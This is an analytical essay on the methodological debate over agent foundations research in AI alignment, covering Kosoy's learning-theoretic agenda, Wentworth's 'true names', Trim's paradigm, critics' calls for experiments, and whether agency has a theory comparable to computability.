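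Kosoy also thinks that experiments alone cannot tell people what to expect from new kinds of AI. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo asked her why researchers should not just collect data on existing systems and revise the theory whenever it fails. She answered that a trend may predict the next step but fail soon after, because the system's behaviour changes abruptly or engineers switch to other algorithms. Her last, more modest reason is that a theory's concepts can help people think even if they never calculate anything, as heat, work and entropy help them think about engines.

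### What a guarantee would look like

Much of Kosoy's agenda concerns guarantees about learning. AIXI does as well as possible on average over its weighted collection of worlds, but a good average does not ensure good results in the actual world. Learning theorists usually want a proof that the learner will eventually do nearly as well as possible in every world of a given class.

They often state such a guarantee as a limit on regret, the reward that a learner loses by not knowing from the start which world it is in:

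$$\text{regret}(T) = \text{best achievable reward over } T \text{ steps} - \text{reward the learner expects to get}$$

If the average regret per step shrinks to zero in every world of the class, then in a precise sense the learner has learned what it needed to know.

AIXI has no such guarantee, partly because some choices cannot be undone. Suppose that a learner must press one of two buttons, A or B, and can never go back. In world 1, A leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and B to a reward of 0. In world 2, the rewards are swapped. A learner that presses A with probability $p$ has an expected regret of $(1-p)T$ in world 1 and $pT$ in world 2. At least one of these is $T/2$ or more, whatever $p$ is. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the only way to find out which button is better is to press one.

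Kosoy calls such irreversible situations traps, and the real world is full of them, such as jumping off a cliff. She blames the usual definition of a guarantee, which demands something impossible, rather than the learner. A short proof corrects the definition here, without any experiment.

Excluding traps isn't enough either, because a simple world without traps can still be slow to learn. For example, a terminal might give a reward only after the learner enters the right password of $n$ binary digits, and make the learner start again after a mistake. This world is simple to describe, since the password is only $n$ digits long, and a learner who knew the password could collect the reward in $n$ steps. But a learner who doesn't know it has up to $2^n$ possibilities to try, which for 20 digits means about half a million attempts on average.

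The true world may also not be among the hypotheses that the learner can consider. If Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him, and Bob does the same with Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Kosoy treats Newcomb's problem as a case of this. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the open one. Taking both boxes always seems to gain $1,000, yet agents who take only the closed box end up with more money. Because the predictor simulates the agent, the agent can't hold a full simulation of the predictor.

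To handle such cases, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world. She says it leads to the best behaviour in problems like Newcomb's. A mathematician would recognise this kind of progress, in which an old puzzle turns out to be a special case of a more general difficulty.

### Where the world enters the mathematics

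Kosoy thinks theorists can go far without new data, for a reason similar to Altair's. She told Petillo that algorithms are mathematical objects, so people can study them mathematically, whereas a physicist without data is stuck. She adds that the answers also depend on whatever properties of the real world one has to assume, which require empirical input. But she thinks it very plausible that physics and the other sciences already supply enough of it.

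Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, shows why this qualification matters. Theorems show that a neural network cannot feasibly learn from arbitrary data, even when some setting of its parameters would fit the data perfectly. Yet in practice, networks learn very well from text, sound and images. Kosoy infers that the real world has some general property that makes it learnable. She guesses that this property has to do with how things consist of parts and how events on different scales can be treated separately, but nobody has described it exactly. For her own theory, she hopes to find a way of weighting hypotheses that is rich enough to cover the real world and still allows efficient learning.

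A proof can show that an algorithm learns efficiently in every world with a certain property, but not that our world has the property. Perhaps someone will derive that from known physics, but so far the clue has come from engineers, who by Kosoy's account found the details of deep learning mostly through trial and error. She also argues for guarantees by observing that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. This hints that intelligent agents have some general guarantee of performance. In both cases, observation helps her choose what to prove. Her programme therefore seems to occupy the middle position that the June 2026 post calls meaningless, but that position is intelligible.

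Kosoy would like experimenters to supply phenomena for theorists to explain, and theorists to tell experimenters which questions are most interesting. In 2023 she hoped to eventually set up an experimental group that would work closely with her. But she thought that theory had fallen behind and that the next researcher or dollar should go to theory.

She sees three ways in which the theory could reach real systems. People might develop a theory of deep learning and combine it with hers. They might design new algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they might build practical systems by analogy with simpler ones for which they have proofs, as engineers already did when they modelled deep Q-learning on an older and better understood algorithm.

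Kosoy gives a general answer to people who ask why a particular subproblem matters for safety. In this view, if an AI lacks any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has that aspect and nobody knows why or how, it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large unknown is likely to make the designers miss. This answer would justify work on every basic question about agents, which gives theorists a reason to favour it. It also depends on the target being small. Someone who thinks training steers AI systems fairly reliably towards what people want could accept that our understanding has large gaps and still expect an acceptable result.

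Kosoy judges the theory by how rich it becomes, how well it connects with other knowledge, how much it explains and whether it is useful. None of these is a proof, and a critic may find them too easy to satisfy, but they go beyond checking that the theorems are correct. In 2023 she reported that she had found no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project and that most of the work lay ahead. A later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions several new publications and names the shortage of competent researchers as the main limit. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* index lists three papers by Kosoy on sequence prediction, dated between April and September 2026.

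### Science before engineering

Garrabrant and Demski say their work relates to other alignment research as science relates to engineering. *Embedded Agency* already draws this distinction at its start, separating the engineering problem of building a machine that learns and pursues goals in the physical world from the problem of saying what such a machine would be. Demski and Garrabrant think people don't understand optimization even in theory, apart from methods that amount to finding things one doesn't understand and seeing whether they achieve the goal. AI companies have made a great deal of engineering progress that way, but they don't yet have what a scientist would call an explanation.

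MIRI took the same position before the present dispute. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that people should not only be confident that a system will behave well but also have a solid formal understanding of why that confidence is justified. It says this requires theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that behave as intended in situations their programmers never foresaw.

On this view, researchers' reasons for choosing a field can differ from what they do in it day to day. In a LessWrong discussion of what agent foundations should do next, one participant compared it with climate science. Climate scientists may choose their subject and their problems because they want to reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is trying to understand the climate. No journal would reject a paper for not showing how to cut emissions. Similarly, an agent foundations researcher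 could study how stable goals are, or whether a system can optimize strongly within limits, and leave others to work out which goals people want. The comparison explains why the work looks so remote from its purpose. It does less to show that the field's methods resemble those of climate science, which has data from thermometers and ice cores.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", published in October 2018, is the best-known defence of this order of work. It is set in a world where people are building increasingly powerful rockets without knowing Newton's mechanics or calculus. Beth works at an institute concerned with how to send a rocket to the moon, and Alfonso cannot see the point of her work. Her colleagues are trying to work out how to fire a cannonball from a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it circles the planet for ever. Alfonso objects that the real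 Earth has an atmosphere, and that nobody plans to reach the moon by cannon.

Beth uses the cannon as a simple case, not as a proposed way to launch anything. She argues that people who cannot solve it do not yet understand how things move in space, and that more powerful engines or careful testing on the ground will not make up for this. They can add air and fuel to the calculation once they have solved the simple case. Yudkowsky uses the airless Earth to represent models such as the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

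The dialogue answers the charge that idealised models must be useless. Physics students still begin with frictionless surfaces, and nobody concludes that mechanics is useless for real ones. But readers side with Beth at once because they already know that there is a simple theory of motion and that the cannonball is a good first step towards it. They don't know whether agency has such a theory, or whether the idealised models are a good first step towards one. Beth could have made the same arguments just as confidently if there had been no theory of motion to find. The dialogue helps readers see what success would look like, but it doesn't make success more likely.

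People in the field disagree about how closely its idealisations resemble frictionless surfaces in physics. One LessWrong reader thought non-Euclidean geometry a better comparison, because researchers study a strange alternate world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. Many features of real decisions turn out to have counterparts in that world, even though it isn't a simplified version of ours. Others replied that the models are so idealised only because the mathematics is still inadequate, and that a major aim of the field is to find theories that don't need such assumptions. The geometry comparison suits someone who thinks of the field as mathematics and can be pleased by a surprising counterpart. If the field is an early science, researchers also have to show how their results apply to the real world.

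### Definitions that hold under pressure

John Wentworth's March 2022 essay "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation" gives a more specific reason for doing the theory first. It starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it. A designer who cannot state the goal exactly gives an AI system a proxy for it. The harder the system optimizes the proxy, the more likely it is to find cases where the proxy and the goal differ. Better engineering won't remove this danger if nobody can say what the goal is.

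Wentworth thinks some definitions do not break in this way, and calls them "true names". His main example concerns an electronic device that gives off a faint radio signal. The designers want to stop anyone from learning the device's secrets from the signal, so they make the signal uncorrelated with what happens inside. A clever listener still recovers the secrets, because correlation detects only one kind of dependence.

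A small case shows how this can happen. Let the secret $X$ be $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability, and let the signal be $Y = X^2$. The correlation between them is exactly zero. Yet a listener who receives $Y = 0$ knows the secret for certain, and one who receives $Y = 1$ has ruled out one of the three possibilities. The designers should have used mutual information, which measures dependence of every kind:

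$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, so the signal clearly leaks information about the secret. If it were zero, no listener could learn anything about the secret from the signal, regardless of their intelligence or computing power. Wentworth hopes that agent foundations can find equally good definitions for the concepts that matter in alignment, such as human values and optimization.

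This gives the field something like a test. A proposed definition fails if someone can describe a strategy that satisfies it but defeats its purpose, and a theorem that covers every possible strategy is strong evidence for the definition. Researchers can do much of this on paper. But the guarantee covers only what the model includes. A listener might ignore the radio signal and measure the device's power consumption, and the designers would need to know about devices as well as information theory to anticipate that. Mutual information is also a favourable example, because "learning something from a signal" was already fairly clear before anyone made it exact. It is much less clear that human values have a true name.

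### A paradigm built from thought experiments

Tristan Trim's November 2025 essay, a response to Altair's, explains how researchers could look for the right definitions without a laboratory. Trim treats mathematics as deduction done well, statistics as induction done well, and science as a combination of the two. Induction here means the habit of expecting observed trends to continue.

Trim thinks mathematicians find their axioms by a process much like science, with thought experiments in place of real ones. Thought experiments are quick and take few resources, so a researcher can explore a very large space of possible definitions. They also work on abstract structures that can't be studied in a laboratory. Trim suspects that most scientists do something similar before they have a hypothesis worth testing. Agent foundations is at that stage. It is developing a paradigm, and should produce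 a model that lets people reason about superintelligent AI.

Like Altair, Trim thinks the first serious failure with a superintelligence could be the last, so nobody could learn about it by trial and error. Experiments would become useful again if researchers could show that some aspect of a superintelligence must behave like something they can study safely, but Trim holds that they would have to show this by deduction, and so people must, for the first time, get a model right by deduction alone.

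That conclusion is stronger than the rest of the essay supports. Deduction needs premises, and Trim says these come from intuition trained by experience and from collected examples whose details the model has to fit. He grants that it would be a serious problem if nobody in the field had worked with real machine learning systems. So his researchers rely on observation indirectly. He also admits that thought experiments depend on who performs them. Two chemists who disagree about a reaction can run it again, but two theorists with different intuitions may each find that their own thought experiment confirms what they already believed.

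Trim's own candidate for the paradigm is "outcome influencing systems", which he proposes on the grounds that people worry about AI systems bringing about outcomes they do not want. He rejects several existing accounts of agents, including those that define them as thinking things, as loops of observation and action, or as maximizers of some quantity. His proposal keeps attention on the danger, but it appears to cover even more than Altair's notion of optimization, which already included a ball in a crater. Trim has also yet to derive anything from it that would surprise a supporter of one of the rejected accounts.

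### A study with no last page

All these defenders expect success to produce a theory of agents, or at least its foundations. Kaarel, a commenter on Altair's essay *Agent foundations*, instead thinks that the study of thinking is open-ended and that there is no final "theory of agents" to find.

Another LessWrong writer gave a reason to suspect this. Agents invent theories and then use them, so a complete account of what agents do would have to include whatever they invent, and would never be finished. The writer hoped that there might still be a core theory, but did not know how to say what belongs to it. Someone who holds that the field is mathematics could answer that number theory will never be finished either, yet its basic concepts have long been clear. Kaarel's view is a problem for answer (a) in the June 2026 post only if the basic concepts themselves keep changing as thinkers develop.

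An open-ended study can still have definite tasks. In an exchange involving Bagiński and Kaarel, one participant proposed a monograph on "coherence", the quality of an agent whose actions and goals do not undermine one another. Whoever wrote it would list the properties that people call coherence, work out which are equivalent or tend to occur together, and investigate which grow as a mind becomes more capable. They could do this well without believing that it brought a final theory any closer. It is harder to say what would make someone who sees the study as open-ended give up, since there is always more to learn about thinking. A funder with a limited time horizon would have to judge each task separately.

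| View | What counts as progress | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| A priori theory of agency (LessWrong post, June 2026) | Concepts and proofs that join into a self-contained theory, including proofs that some questions have no solution | The question proves meaningless, breaks up into other questions, or makes sense only within a wider theory |
| Learning-theoretic mathematics (Kosoy) | Theorems or well-supported conjectures about what agents can learn and which designs are safe; links with other fields | No rich theory develops, or its assumptions do not hold in real systems |
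| Science before engineering (Demski and Garrabrant; Yudkowsky) | Less confusion about how an agent could work even in a simple case | The simple cases stay puzzling, or nobody can extend their solutions to real machines |
| True names (Wentworth) | A definition that provably holds however hard a system optimizes | A strategy that satisfies the definition and defeats its purpose |
| Paradigm from thought experiments (Trim) | A model that fits the known examples and lets people reason about superintelligence | A model that misses important examples or supports no useful deductions |
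| Open-ended study of thinking (Kaarel) | A clearer understanding of one more part of thinking | Particular inquiries that clarify nothing; the lack of a final theory does not count |

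## The critics' case: theory without experiment goes astray

Most of these standards of success depend on the researchers' own sense that a definition is right, a sense the field's critics do not trust. The anonymous writer who replied to Altair under *Agent foundations* thinks a theorist who sees no use for experiments cannot discover that a theory is wrong for the problem at hand.

### How a wrong model survives

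The critic argues that for every simple mathematical model that captures how a complicated system behaves, there are "a million times more" that look similar but miss what matters. The wrong models can be just as consistent and elegant, and people can prove just as many theorems from them. They fail only when someone applies them to new cases. Even a model that looks like the right one on paper may make very different predictions.

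The million is a figure of speech, but suppose that a million candidate models really did look equally good on paper and only one was right. If each test ruled out half of the remaining wrong models, 20 tests would leave about one wrong model, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. The argument therefore depends on where the tests come from, since a researcher with no tests cannot choose even between two models. Altair's examples (the rolling ball, the bottle cap and so on) provide some tests, but an example rules out very few definitions if researchers wrote them all to fit it.

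A reader of an earlier version of the argument doubted that there would be so many rival models. In this reader's experience, only a handful could plausibly capture a given kind of situation, and someone who finds hundreds has probably failed to ignore differences that don't matter. But the reader agreed that research progress is hard without concrete feedback.

In that earlier exchange, the critic also used the point to explain why some fields do well. Wentworth had written that physicists tend to make headway on the hardest problems in alignment. The critic asked whether physicists have succeeded because they are unusually able or because experiments and astronomical observations make their theories easier to check than to invent. If the checks explain their success, they won't repeat it in a field without such checks.

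Altair says he cannot experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet. The critic compares this with the search for a room-temperature superconductor. Nobody has found one, but scientists can still measure related materials that superconduct only when cold. The critic thinks researchers in agent foundations can similarly study humans, who are intelligent and at least sometimes act as agents, and present AI models, which are easy to question. Researchers can check any consequences a theory of agency has for either. If it has none, the critic sees no reason to expect it to fit the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy.

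Altair believes researchers have enough information, but the critic also points out that they do not yet know in which respects people behave like agents and in which they do not. The critic would like researchers in agent foundations to answer this question. It also arises for the AI models that people want to make safe, and the critic thinks it may be the most important question the field could answer.

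Even a correct theorem can mislead someone who doesn't know when it matters. The critic's example comes from complexity theory, on which Dovetail hopes to model its own results. Theorists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, $n$. But a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time can hide an enormous constant factor. An algorithm that takes $10^{30} \times n^2$ steps counts as fast by this definition and one that takes $2^n$ steps does not, yet the second is quicker for every input up to size 113. The first is quicker from size 114 onward, but by then a machine that performs a billion steps a second would need more than $10^{17}$ years to run either.

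The critic would care much less about complexity theory if it didn't also help people see where its results apply, and wants the same from agent foundations. The example helps the defenders a little, because anyone can work out the constant on paper, though not how large the real inputs are or how fast the machine runs.

### Leahy's remark about abstract reasoning

The critic quotes Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, who wrote that people are "really, really bad" at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they are in regular contact with reality. Longer chains are more likely to contain an error. If each of 20 independent steps has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the whole argument has only about a 36 per cent chance ($0.95^{20}$) of being sound.

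A proof largely avoids this problem because other people can check each step until the chance of a mistake is tiny, as they can for the five-and-ten problem. But those checks do not cover the proof's definitions or whether they fit real machines, so Leahy's warning applies fully to both.

Leahy made his remark in a comment on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), a post about what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. He was not writing about agent foundations. He expected building a company to clear up more of his philosophical confusion than thinking in isolation would, though he added that he might be totally wrong. When someone asked for examples of people who had succeeded this way, he asked in return which questions people can make progress on without constant feedback. He pointed out that physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to get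 small amounts of evidence about the world. He thinks people should be suspicious of any apparent success achieved without such checks.

In the same comment, though, Leahy said that people did find a deep and universal account of computation, which is the defenders' favourite precedent. The feedback he recommends, from customers and investors, also has little to do with agents in general. It may well improve a founder's judgement, but it's hard to see how it would show a theorist that a definition of optimization is wrong. His remark is a good reason to distrust unchecked thinking, but it leaves open which check an agent foundations researcher should use.

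### Altair's reply to the critic

Altair answered that the critic had exaggerated his position. By "experiments" he had meant things like running PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, not all contact with reality. Some people find it odd that he never uses PyTorch. Nor had he meant "what I'm doing" to cover everything he would ever do. When he tries to formulate a conjecture, he says, he is "constantly fretting" about whether his assumptions match reality. He doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, but once he does, he says he will work out concrete ways to apply it. In August 2025 he had been working on this for a little over three years and would not have been surprised to need a few more. He suspects that he and his critics disagree partly because they have different expectations of how long such work takes.

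This is a fair answer to the charge that he has no way of finding his mistakes. He reports that researchers throw away even more work before it becomes a theorem than afterwards, so they must be finding fault with it somehow. Other people can also find problems without experiments. Donald Hobson, another commenter on the essay, pointed out that an empty Python terminal, where a programmer types commands, is in a sense already a corrigible AI, because it does whatever the programmer tells it. Hobson felt that something was missing from this but struggled to say what. Anyone who proposes a definition of corrigibility now has to accept the terminal or give a reason for excluding it.

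But Altair's reply mostly puts off answering the critic's main point. He stops fretting about an assumption once he is satisfied, and the colleagues he consults may share his intuitions. A measurement can reveal an error even when everyone is satisfied, but Altair expects to face that kind of check only after he has a theory.

Whether he can reasonably wait depends on how much work a mistake would waste. If he has settled on the wrong notion of optimization and built an account of agents on it, he could lose several years of theorems when he finds out. His own description suggests that he is still comparing rough ideas and has built little on any of them, in which case he would lose much less. However, he could say in any year that there is no theory to test yet, however badly the work was going, so he or his funders need some other way to decide when to stop.

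Starting with experiments would not necessarily solve the problem. One commenter had long suspected that smooth cellular automata, simulated worlds in which each point changes according to the points around it, could reveal something about agency, but gave "confusing non-answers" whenever they tried to say why. Someone who ran such a simulation without a claim to test might see interesting patterns but learn nothing about whether a definition was wrong.

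Nate Showell, who compared agent foundations with string theory, objected that the field makes no testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair replied that he is trying to build a theory that does. Showell asked to see any such predictions he had, and said he doubted that the field's idealised models were relevant because it had persistently failed to connect them with real systems.

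Altair's reply to Showell is hard to reconcile with his own essay, which says that present AI models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He could answer that a good theory of agency should also predict how partial agents behave. But then the behaviour of present systems would be evidence for or against his theory. The critic would be right that people could learn something by testing the theory on those systems, and the two would disagree only about when to start.

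### Equations that are more exact than the idea

In 2026 a newcomer to alignment research compared agent foundations with continental philosophy, a mainly French and German tradition they had studied at college. The comparison centres on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Sigmund Freud had developed the first modern theory of the unconscious, and later researchers advanced the subject but found little support for many of his specific claims. Lacan built on Freud's work with a new vocabulary, algebraic symbols and graphs. The newcomer admits that these are fun to decipher and that using them makes a student feel clever, but thinks that writers in this style borrow the formulas of science without its methods.

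Reading about decision theory and deceptive AI reminded the newcomer uncannily of those classes. The arguments seemed to move from one metaphor to the next, and the assumptions behind them were hard to trace. The newcomer thinks LessWrong makes this worse because people use it both to share half-formed ideas and to publish research. Writers often open a post with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are. The newcomer thinks this is honestly meant, but that in practice people treat it as permission to claim anything.

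The newcomer's main example is a series of posts about "boundaries" by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch suggests that boundaries matter for describing what agents do and prefer. Early in the series he illustrates the idea with an employee who does or doesn't keep work separate from personal life, and later he formalises it as an approximate, directed and dynamic Markov blanket.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of a system off from the rest. A cell's membrane is roughly one. If we knew the exact state of the membrane, learning about the cell's surroundings would tell us nothing more about the chemistry inside. In symbols, the inside and the outside are independent once we know the blanket:

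$$P(\text{inside}, \text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = P(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket}) \times P(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket})$$

An approximate blanket lets a little influence through. "Directed" means that the definition deals with influence in a particular direction, and "dynamic" means that it deals with influence from one moment to the next.

The newcomer liked Critch's series, thinks boundaries are a useful idea, and notes that other theorists had already used Markov blankets to mark where an agent ends. But the newcomer worries that the formula is more precise than the idea can support, because such boundaries are inherently approximate.

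Critch's own example can show how a formula may fail to capture the everyday idea of a boundary. Suppose an employee reads every work message at night, and each piece of bad news ruins the evening. If the office affects the evening only through these messages, they form a perfect Markov blanket. Once we know what they contained, knowing the state of the office would not help us predict the evening any better. Yet most people would say that this employee has terrible boundaries. To capture the everyday idea, a definition would have to include something else, perhaps which influences the employee has agreed to let in. This is a problem for the bare definition of a blanket, but not necessarily for everything Critch does with it.

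The case also gives the defenders an argument. While people had only the word "boundary", nobody could have shown that it failed to match anything. An exact definition gave them a claim they could test, and the test took only one imaginary employee. Precision helps people find their mistakes if they keep looking for awkward cases, though it misleads them if they stop at the formula.

One defender of the field's mathematics compares it to the way physicists and economists use mathematics to sketch a problem roughly, as other people use words. Chris Leong, who has criticised the field on LessWrong, accepts that they can do this, but worries that someone who stumbles on a mathematical model can easily fall into confirmation bias, noticing what supports the model and overlooking the rest, instead of asking whether it makes sense from first principles. The anonymous critic similarly thinks that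 mathematics gives people a feeling of certainty that is unjustified until they know that the model suits the problem.

Leong asks for harder thinking rather than experiments, so Altair could accept this criticism without changing his mind about laboratories. Leong also presents it as a worry about what is happening in the field. Establishing it would require showing that researchers kept a model after finding a case it handled badly, or that they didn't look for such cases.

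### Too vague, too formal, or both

Some readers of the newcomer's post thought its complaints were inconsistent. One pointed out that the newcomer accuses the field of both having too little rigour and caring too much about it. This reader argued that if the problem is formalism without contact with reality, the field is more like analytic philosophy, which prizes logic and exact argument, than continental philosophy. The comparison with continental philosophy suits the complaint that the field is vague.

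Both complaints can be true of the same work, though, if its equations are exact but their link to the world is vague. The employee's ruined evening is an example. The theorist then needs to state the link, which adding or removing equations won't do. In the comments, the newcomer asks for roughly this, advising theorists to make their assumptions explicit, ideally as a set of axioms, so that others can judge whether they are defensible.

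Other objections were about the facts. The newcomer partly blames the wordy, metaphorical style of Yudkowsky's essays. A reader replied that his technical articles are concise and contain no stories, and named several researchers as counterexamples, including Kosoy, Wentworth and Paul Christiano. The same reader thought that analytic philosophers also often begin with thought experiments, without ever establishing axioms. Another asked which researchers outside the circle around MIRI had become averse to evidence. The newcomer agreed that the examples could be better and said that the post was not a critique of agent foundations as such. The post contains a warning and a few examples, and showing that the whole field has this fault would require going through its papers.

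One reader replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so theorists who seem averse to experiments are only acknowledging where experiments are impossible. The reader added that nobody knows whether most experimental safety work is relevant to the systems that people fear, so an experimenter could collect correct results about present AI models for years and still be wrong about what matters. The reader would rather spend decades trying to invent a way to study what nobody can yet observe than study everything that current methods can reach.

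Theorists sometimes accuse experimenters of searching under the street lamp, where the light is good, instead of where the answer is. The anonymous critic had already been half-tempted to say the same of theorists who study toy models, because these models leave out the details that could show whether an approach is on the right track. The critic admitted to not fully endorsing this passage and to being a bit unfair in it. Both theorists and experimenters can get clear answers to questions that turn out not to be the important ones. But experimenters at least find out when a claim about present systems is false, while theorists may not have made a claim about any existing system.

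### Why the explanations keep failing

The anonymous critic praises Altair for trying to explain the field, but takes his failure, and that of nearly everyone else on LessWrong, as evidence against the field itself. The critic argues that many people have tried, with different styles and arguments, so their writing is unlikely to be the cause.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose that every explanation would fail if the field made no sense, and that 80 per cent would fail if it made sense but was hard to explain. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds that the field makes no sense by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and ten multiply them by about nine. But if one obstacle caused all ten failures, they count for little more than a single failure.

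Agent foundations is hard to explain for reasons besides bad writing. Researchers have not agreed on what an agent is, so anyone explaining the field must do so without its main definition. People expect the field to be either mathematics or science and judge it accordingly, and Altair thinks they lack a shared concept for anything in between. Researchers have not settled which it is either, as Trim noted in *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*.

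The name "agent foundations" also covers different kinds of work. Showell thought the field's method was to reason about idealised superintelligent systems. Altair told him that some researchers do this but most don't, and that Garrabrant, Demski and Wentworth mostly work in other ways. Altair added that the field is not yet cohesive and its existing work is not easy to understand. Readers who find that explanations of the field don't match may therefore be reading about different programmes.

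Some explanations do succeed, as Altair's comparison with the theory of computation did for Bagiński. But Bagiński had already worked with Altair, and an explanation that satisfies insiders, as some presumably satisfied Lacan's readers, may still be wrong.

People can also explain particular results without much trouble. A logician can follow the five-and-ten proof without any view about AI. But outsiders mostly fail to see why such results should help anyone build a safe machine. The anonymous critic asked why people in AI safety should give money or status to a branch of mathematics that isn't concerned with saving the world. Altair answered that reducing the risk from AI is "unequivocally, 100%" his goal. The critic believed him but said the essay still hadn't made the connection clear. The failed explanations are therefore better evidence about this connection than about whether the individual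 results make sense.

Native speakers usually agree on which sentences are grammatical, even if they cannot state the rules. Someone could test for similar agreement among researchers by giving them a set of unfamiliar systems and asking them separately which ones are agents. If their answers agreed, they would probably share a concept that they had not yet put into words, but if the answers varied widely, the critic's explanation would be more plausible.

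### Errors that nobody can find and errors that somebody has found

Critics sometimes confuse the charge that the field's methods cannot detect error with the charge that its results are false, but the two need different evidence. To show that the methods cannot detect error, a critic would have to find mistaken claims that survived for years because researchers had no way to expose them, or, more directly, give researchers a definition with a hidden flaw and see whether they find it. Neither would require showing that a current result is wrong. To show that a result is false, a critic needs a counterexample, a faulty step in the proof, or a real system that behaves differently from what the theory predicts.

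The anonymous critic's main example of a bad result is Wentworth's work on human values. Wentworth said he had a model of an agent that resolved his own most pressing confusions about what kind of thing human values are. According to the critic, many LessWrong users have explained in detail why his hypotheses are incompatible with reality. If those users are right, some of the field's results are false. But that would also count against the claim that nobody can detect such errors, since the users did so by arguing from what people already know about human beings.

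The critic answers that Wentworth carried on despite the criticism because his conclusions still made sense inside his own mathematical models. The critic adds that when Wentworth tried to close the gap between theory and practice quickly and create something useful, he failed. Two years earlier, Wentworth had called it a potential red flag when theory progresses faster than expected and practice more slowly, though he was not yet worried. The failed attempt is weak evidence about the theory, since practical projects fail for many reasons.

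This suggests a more defensible version of the charge about methods, which is that people can find errors in agent foundations by argument, but nothing forces a researcher to acknowledge them. The critic thinks experiments are valuable because they force people to discard ideas. When aysja, another commenter, pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, the critic replied that this is how the system should work, because people drop a theory after its predictions fail. Experimenters can also be stubborn, but a failed prediction is harder to explain away than a hostile comment. A critic could support this version by comparing how long researchers in different fields keep an idea after someone publishes a serious objection to it.

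Altair says he has no theory that makes strong claims, so critics have little to refute with a counterexample yet. They can only question how he is looking for such a theory.

The presence of bad work in the field also settles little, because, as *Bunk in AF* points out, the field's friends and enemies can agree that it exists. To refute the whole project, a critic would have to prove that no general theory of agents is possible, or at least that the search for one is very unlikely to succeed. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, by the same author, observes that nobody has such a refutation, and that people instead fail to find a theory and give up. The next researcher then cannot tell whether the idea was wrong or its author ran out of time or money.

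## Whether agency has a simple theory

Defenders of agent foundations have not shown that a general theory of agents exists, but most of them cite the theory of computation as a precedent. Logicians defined computation without reference to gears, transistors or clerks with pencils, and that abstract definition still supported a rich theory. The defenders assume that a similarly abstract definition of agency would also support one.

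### Why the idea of computation survived

In the 1930s several logicians tried to define exactly which functions of whole numbers a person could calculate by following fixed rules, and their definitions looked nothing like one another.

- A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of instructions. The tape starts with two strokes, a blank square and three more strokes. The machine moves to the blank, writes a stroke there, goes on to the end and erases the last stroke. Five strokes remain.
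- In Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, everything is a function, and to calculate is to substitute one expression into another. The number 2 means "apply a function twice" and 3 means "apply it three times". To add them, one applies the function three times and then twice more.
- The recursive functions are those that one can build from zero and "add one" by a few permitted steps, which include an open-ended search for the smallest number with some property. Two equations, $m + 0 = m$ and $m + (n+1) = (m+n) + 1$, give addition, so that $2 + 3 = ((2 + 1) + 1) + 1 = 5$.

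By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Alan Turing had proved that these definitions pick out the same functions. The proofs translate one definition into another. Lambda expressions can imitate every step used to build a recursive function. A Turing machine can carry out the substitutions of the lambda calculus, because they only involve moving symbols around. A machine's tape and current instruction can be coded as a single number, so that a recursive function can calculate each move by arithmetic.

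The definitions of computability might not have agreed. The primitive recursive functions, which exclude open-ended search, had looked like a reasonable candidate until 1928, when Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that anyone can calculate by rule but that grows faster than any of them. This mathematical result showed that the definition was too narrow.

If the logicians had each made an arbitrary choice, their definitions would have been unlikely to coincide. The equivalence still can't prove that any of the definitions captures the everyday idea of calculation, because that idea is informal. The shared concept also has substantive consequences. Turing showed, for example, that no program, on any hardware, can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

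### Whether definitions of agency agree

Nobody has proved anything comparable for agency, and the current definitions disagree even about simple cases such as a chess program. The program seems to fit Dovetail's description of an agent, since it has a model of the board, a representation of winning and a way to choose moves. But Jon Garcia, a commenter under *Agent foundations*, sees agents as systems that actively keep their internal state within the limits they need to survive, and can also represent and pursue arbitrary goals. A chess program does nothing to keep itself going, so it would not be an agent by his definition.

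The biologist Michael Levin would reject the question because, according to *Properties of current AIs and some predictions*, he considers debates about which systems are agents mostly futile. He would instead test which way of treating a system lets people predict and control it most efficiently. For example, someone playing against a chess program does best to assume that it wants to win, while a technician repairing the machine does better to think about its circuits.

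Agents made up of other agents are a further difficulty for a simple theory. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematical account of them, and its author thinks no good one exists. In such an account, the whole should itself be an agent, like its parts. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent.

To show that such accounts describe one thing, theorists would need translations like those of the 1930s. Work on the agent structure problem, the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure, is one attempt. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* suggests another. It separates "inductors", which know the universe, from "interveners", which act in it, and asks whether every inductor is also an intervener and vice versa. A thermostat and a weather-forecasting program suggest not, at least for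 weak systems.

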